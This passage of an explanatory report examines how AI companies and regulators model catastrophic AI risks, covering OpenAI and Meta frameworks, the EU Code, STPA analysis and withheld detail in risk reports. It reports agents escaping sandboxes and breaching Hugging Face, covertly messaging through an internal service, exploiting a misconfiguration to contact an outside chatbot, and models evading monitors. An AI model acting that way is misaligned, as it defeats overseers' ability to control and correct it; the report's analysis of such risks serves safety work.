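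The rule fails when the possible loss is enormous. Stix and colleagues price human extinction at $550 trillion, so a $100 billion precaution would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.02%. If L also includes all future generations, the threshold falls so low that almost any claimed risk would exceed it. People cannot tell a one-in-a-billion danger from a one-in-a-trillion danger by thinking about it, and they could not afford every precaution such figures would justify.

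A precaution may also increase the danger. Nitrites in cured meat can form substances that cause cancer, but American officials decided against banning them because they also prevent botulism. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Nobody is alarmed, companies continue to build stronger systems, and one of them destroys humanity in 2040. The story is speculative and a poor reason to allow the destruction of a city, but it illustrates that the fraction e can be negative. When it is, the precaution is not worth taking, however probable the disaster.

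Estimating e requires some knowledge of the mechanism, even when p comes from a general argument. The limits on CFCs worked because chemists knew that reducing CFCs would reduce chlorine. A planner who believes only that a superintelligent AI will somehow win cannot tell whether tighter permissions would make that less likely.

The rule also treats the decision as a single choice between acting and doing nothing. In 1976 one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have avoided most of the harm, since no clearer sign ever came. The other experts feared that distribution would take too long, as it had in 1957, when the flu arrived earlier than expected and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began. Waiting for a clearer sign works only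 if the sign comes early enough to act on, and an AI system that hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped would not give one.

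## The detail that developers and regulators require

AI developers have to decide which dangers to prepare for before any of them has happened. Several companies have written rules for this, and governments have begun to write their own. These rules differ in how much of the causal path to harm somebody has to describe, and in what happens when nobody can.

### Criteria at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking a dangerous capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Someone must be able to identify a causal pathway from advanced AI to severe harm. Tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of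 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

OpenAI tracks three capabilities under this version: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, it needs them during development too.

OpenAI puts other risks in a lesser group, "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. Two of these are central to takeover scenarios. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. OpenAI gave them the lower status because their threat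 models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

That verdict on replication is surprising, because copying files and renting servers are among the easiest steps in any scenario to describe in detail. The reason may be OpenAI's definition, which covers only severe harm that doesn't also use a tracked capability. An agent that replicates by hacking, or goes on to design a pathogen, falls largely under another category. A path from replication to thousands of deaths without any tracked capability is much harder to describe.

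OpenAI was also more lenient with self-improvement. It tracks this capability because faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which leaves the final harm almost entirely unspecified. OpenAI could reasonably defend this leniency on the grounds that faster research could make every other safeguard obsolete and that it can measure the speed-up. But the same defence would apply to a model's ability to evade its overseers.

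OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 informed the criteria. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, maps the causal pathways that could produce it, and writes threat scenarios along those pathways. It then tests whether a model would help someone carry out a scenario. Meta asks for slightly more detail than OpenAI because its staff must be able to simulate at least one scenario on the pathway.

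This method ties each test to a step in a described attack. However, Meta's 2025 list covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, where a human attacker supplies the motive. Meta therefore avoided the least developed steps in Carlsmith's argument but left out any catastrophe that begins with a model's own aims.

### The objection to defending only against described moves

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially for autonomous systems. OpenAI's original framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category of threat. The 2025 version instead relies on OpenAI to revise the framework once somebody identifies a new danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, OpenAI removed the residual category from its list of scenarios.

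Mowshowitz's best example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the framework. OpenAI said that many of these risks need society-wide solutions and that they do not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz suspects that the real obstacle was the last criterion, because people can in principle reverse the effects of propaganda. But a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk them out of reversing anything, including the decision to keep using it. This argument gives a mechanism by which recovery would fail, so OpenAI could have considered it under its own criteria.

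His general objection is harder for a company to act on, because nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has described. A company can still take precautions that don't depend on a particular path, such as the permission limits that Stix and colleagues recommend. The possibility of unlisted dangers is a good reason to keep the strength of these precautions independent of the list, but a weaker reason to abandon the criteria for deciding what to measure.

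Other companies have the same gap. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and three colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the 12 would still score only 52%. Hardly any company had a systematic way to look for unknown risks or had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept.

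The scores depend on the choice of criteria and are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, but a shortcoming that nearly all of them share is more informative.

### What the European code requires

The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, names the risks in advance. Every company that signs its safety and security chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory cannot skip loss of control on the grounds that the threat model for it is immature. Meta declined to sign the Code.

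For each risk, signatories must write scenarios and then model the risk, which the Code defines as specifying the pathways by which it might materialise. The modelling must build on the scenarios and use methods that are at least state of the art. Signatories then estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The Code lets them choose the number of scenarios and the level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate". It therefore requires signatories to describe mechanisms but doesn't define when a mechanism is adequate.

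In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, so the modelling is easier.

The document also divides loss of control into three tiers. A first-tier model can reliably complete complex tasks and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A second-tier model broadly matches a human expert at long, complex work and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A third-tier model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is also so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they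 concern self-improvement.

The tiers describe what a model can do, but not where an unwanted aim would come from, what people would do in response, or how one event would lead to another. Capability is only one of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the tiers work better as alarm levels than as a threat model. The third and highest tier is less dependable as an alarm because it begins where monitoring stops being reliable, so a model that belongs there might look much safer in tests.

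### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI gave autonomy a lower priority, and in July 2026 its autonomous agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. This sequence does not show that tracking autonomy would have prevented the breach, although Mowshowitz's warning seemed to have come true.

OpenAI was already tracking the main skill the agents used and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability. The 2025 framework described part of the path, warning that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get past monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated test environments. OpenAI failed to apply this warning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

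More tests of autonomy might have corrected that underestimate, but they could easily have come too late. The framework required most tests before deployment, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the breach, and early evidence that a separate model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".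 By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

The Astra decision is some evidence for explicit criteria. OpenAI had described a danger and set a threshold in 2025, and it slowed down when a model approached the threshold. The 2025 rule was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but OpenAI did not stop completely. In August, some Astra work met new security requirements while much of the rest stayed paused.

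The other changes depend much less on a described path. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at each token (piece of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. This covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are supposed to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

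The announcement also promised an approach that would go beyond the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

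Under the 2025 criteria, somebody has to identify a path to harm before OpenAI tracks the risk. A safety case would instead require the company to explain why the paths it can think of would not lead to harm, and a vague explanation would count against going ahead. The method still depends on a good list of paths, so it only partly answers Mowshowitz.

In November, OpenAI described how it handles models in research, in use by its staff, and after release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Four layers of protection cover these stages: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on the first layer alone during research, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection. In effect, the company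 treats an unwanted aim as possible without requiring an explanation of how it would arise.

### Two engineering methods and an office fridge

Companies that have to model risks can borrow methods from other branches of engineering. A pathway model follows a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* applies this method to AI. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding ways control can fail. The difference between the two can be shown with an invented example in which an office lets an AI agent order its milk and the harm to avoid is milk going sour.

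The hazard is that the agent can buy perishable food on its own. An analyst drawing a pathway model might begin with the scale under the fridge shelf breaking and showing that no milk is left. The agent acts on the reading and places a large order that is still under the spending limit. The supplier emails a confirmation, the manager overlooks it, and the milk arrives and spoils.

The analyst can then multiply conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did. Suppose the scale has a 10% chance of breaking in a year, the agent has a 50% chance of believing it, the order has a 40% chance of getting under the limit, and the manager has a 50% chance of missing the email. The chance of wasted milk by this route is then:

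0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1% a year

Halving any of the four figures halves the result, so the office should start with whichever is easiest to improve. Asking the manager to approve large orders is probably easier than building a better scale.

STPA starts from the losses instead. The office could lose money on sour milk, or people could have no milk for their coffee. The hazards are a fridge with more milk than people can drink before it sours, and a fridge with no milk on a working day.

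The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and how information comes back. The manager can pause the agent and sets its rules. The agent sends orders to the supplier, who fills the fridge. As feedback, the agent gets readings from the scale and the manager gets emails.

The third step takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways:

| How the action could be unsafe | The agent orders milk | The manager pauses the agent |
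|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Stock is low and no order is on its way | The agent is ordering too much and nobody intervenes |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | An earlier order is already on its way | The fridge is nearly empty and nobody else will order |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The office has already run out | The supplier can no longer cancel the order |
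| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because an order is a single act | The pause continues after the problem is fixed |

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen, including whether the controller could be mistaken about the situation. For the agent that orders milk when an earlier order is on its way, suppose the office drinks two litres each working day, and the agent orders ten litres whenever fewer than five are in the fridge. Delivery takes three working days. On Monday morning four litres are left, so the agent orders ten. It orders ten more on Tuesday, when two are left, and another ten on Wednesday, when none are left. Thirty litres arrive between Thursday and the following Monday. If milk keeps for a week, about half of it spoils.

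The scale is accurate and the agent follows its rule exactly, but the rule ignores milk that is already on its way. An analyst who starts by looking for a broken part could easily miss this route because nothing has broken, though they could add it to a pathway model once someone has thought of it. STPA is better at finding such routes, but it does not produce a probability. A company could sensibly use STPA first and then draw pathways for the worst results.

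In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a proposed scheme for controlling an untrusted AI agent and found that the method could identify causes a less structured analysis might miss. The third row of the table also has a real counterpart. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone still has to give that instruction.

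Both methods are limited by how well the analyst understands the system. During the July breach, OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep separate from one another, exchanged messages through an internal service for storing software components. They also reached the internet through that service. A diagram of only the intended connections would have shown neither route. An analyst can reduce this problem by asking how somebody could misuse each shared service, but an agent that looks for new connections will sometimes find one that the analyst missed.

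### When the detail exists but is not public

A company may have a detailed threat model that it cannot safely publish, because the details could help attackers carry out a working attack or evade a monitor. Outsiders then find it hard to tell a mechanism schema from a sketch, since a company could say "we have safeguards against this route" whether or not it had done a detailed analysis.

METR examined such a case in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".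 A conclusion that rests on limited capability needs frequent review because capability changes faster than the rest of the argument.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report could therefore have reasoned correctly and still trusted the monitoring too much.

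Withholding detail can make a company look better than it is, even if nobody intends this. Suppose a monitor catches 18 of 20 attempts to evade it, and the company publishes ten of the cases and withholds the rest for security reasons. The withheld cases include the two successful evasions, which are the most sensitive because they show how to get past the monitor. Readers see that the monitor caught ten attempts out of ten, when its true rate is 90%. These figures are invented and do not describe what Anthropic did. Withholding detail can also make a company look worse than it is, for instance if it hides the company's best defences.

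An outside reviewer can reduce the problem without revealing the secret. METR, for example, told the public which part of the argument the withheld examples affected and in which direction. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

Companies can also adopt rules that make it harder for them to withhold detail selectively. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, lets any employee propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. The group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, so the rules give outsiders less assurance than a reviewer who can see the unpublished cases and report on them independently.
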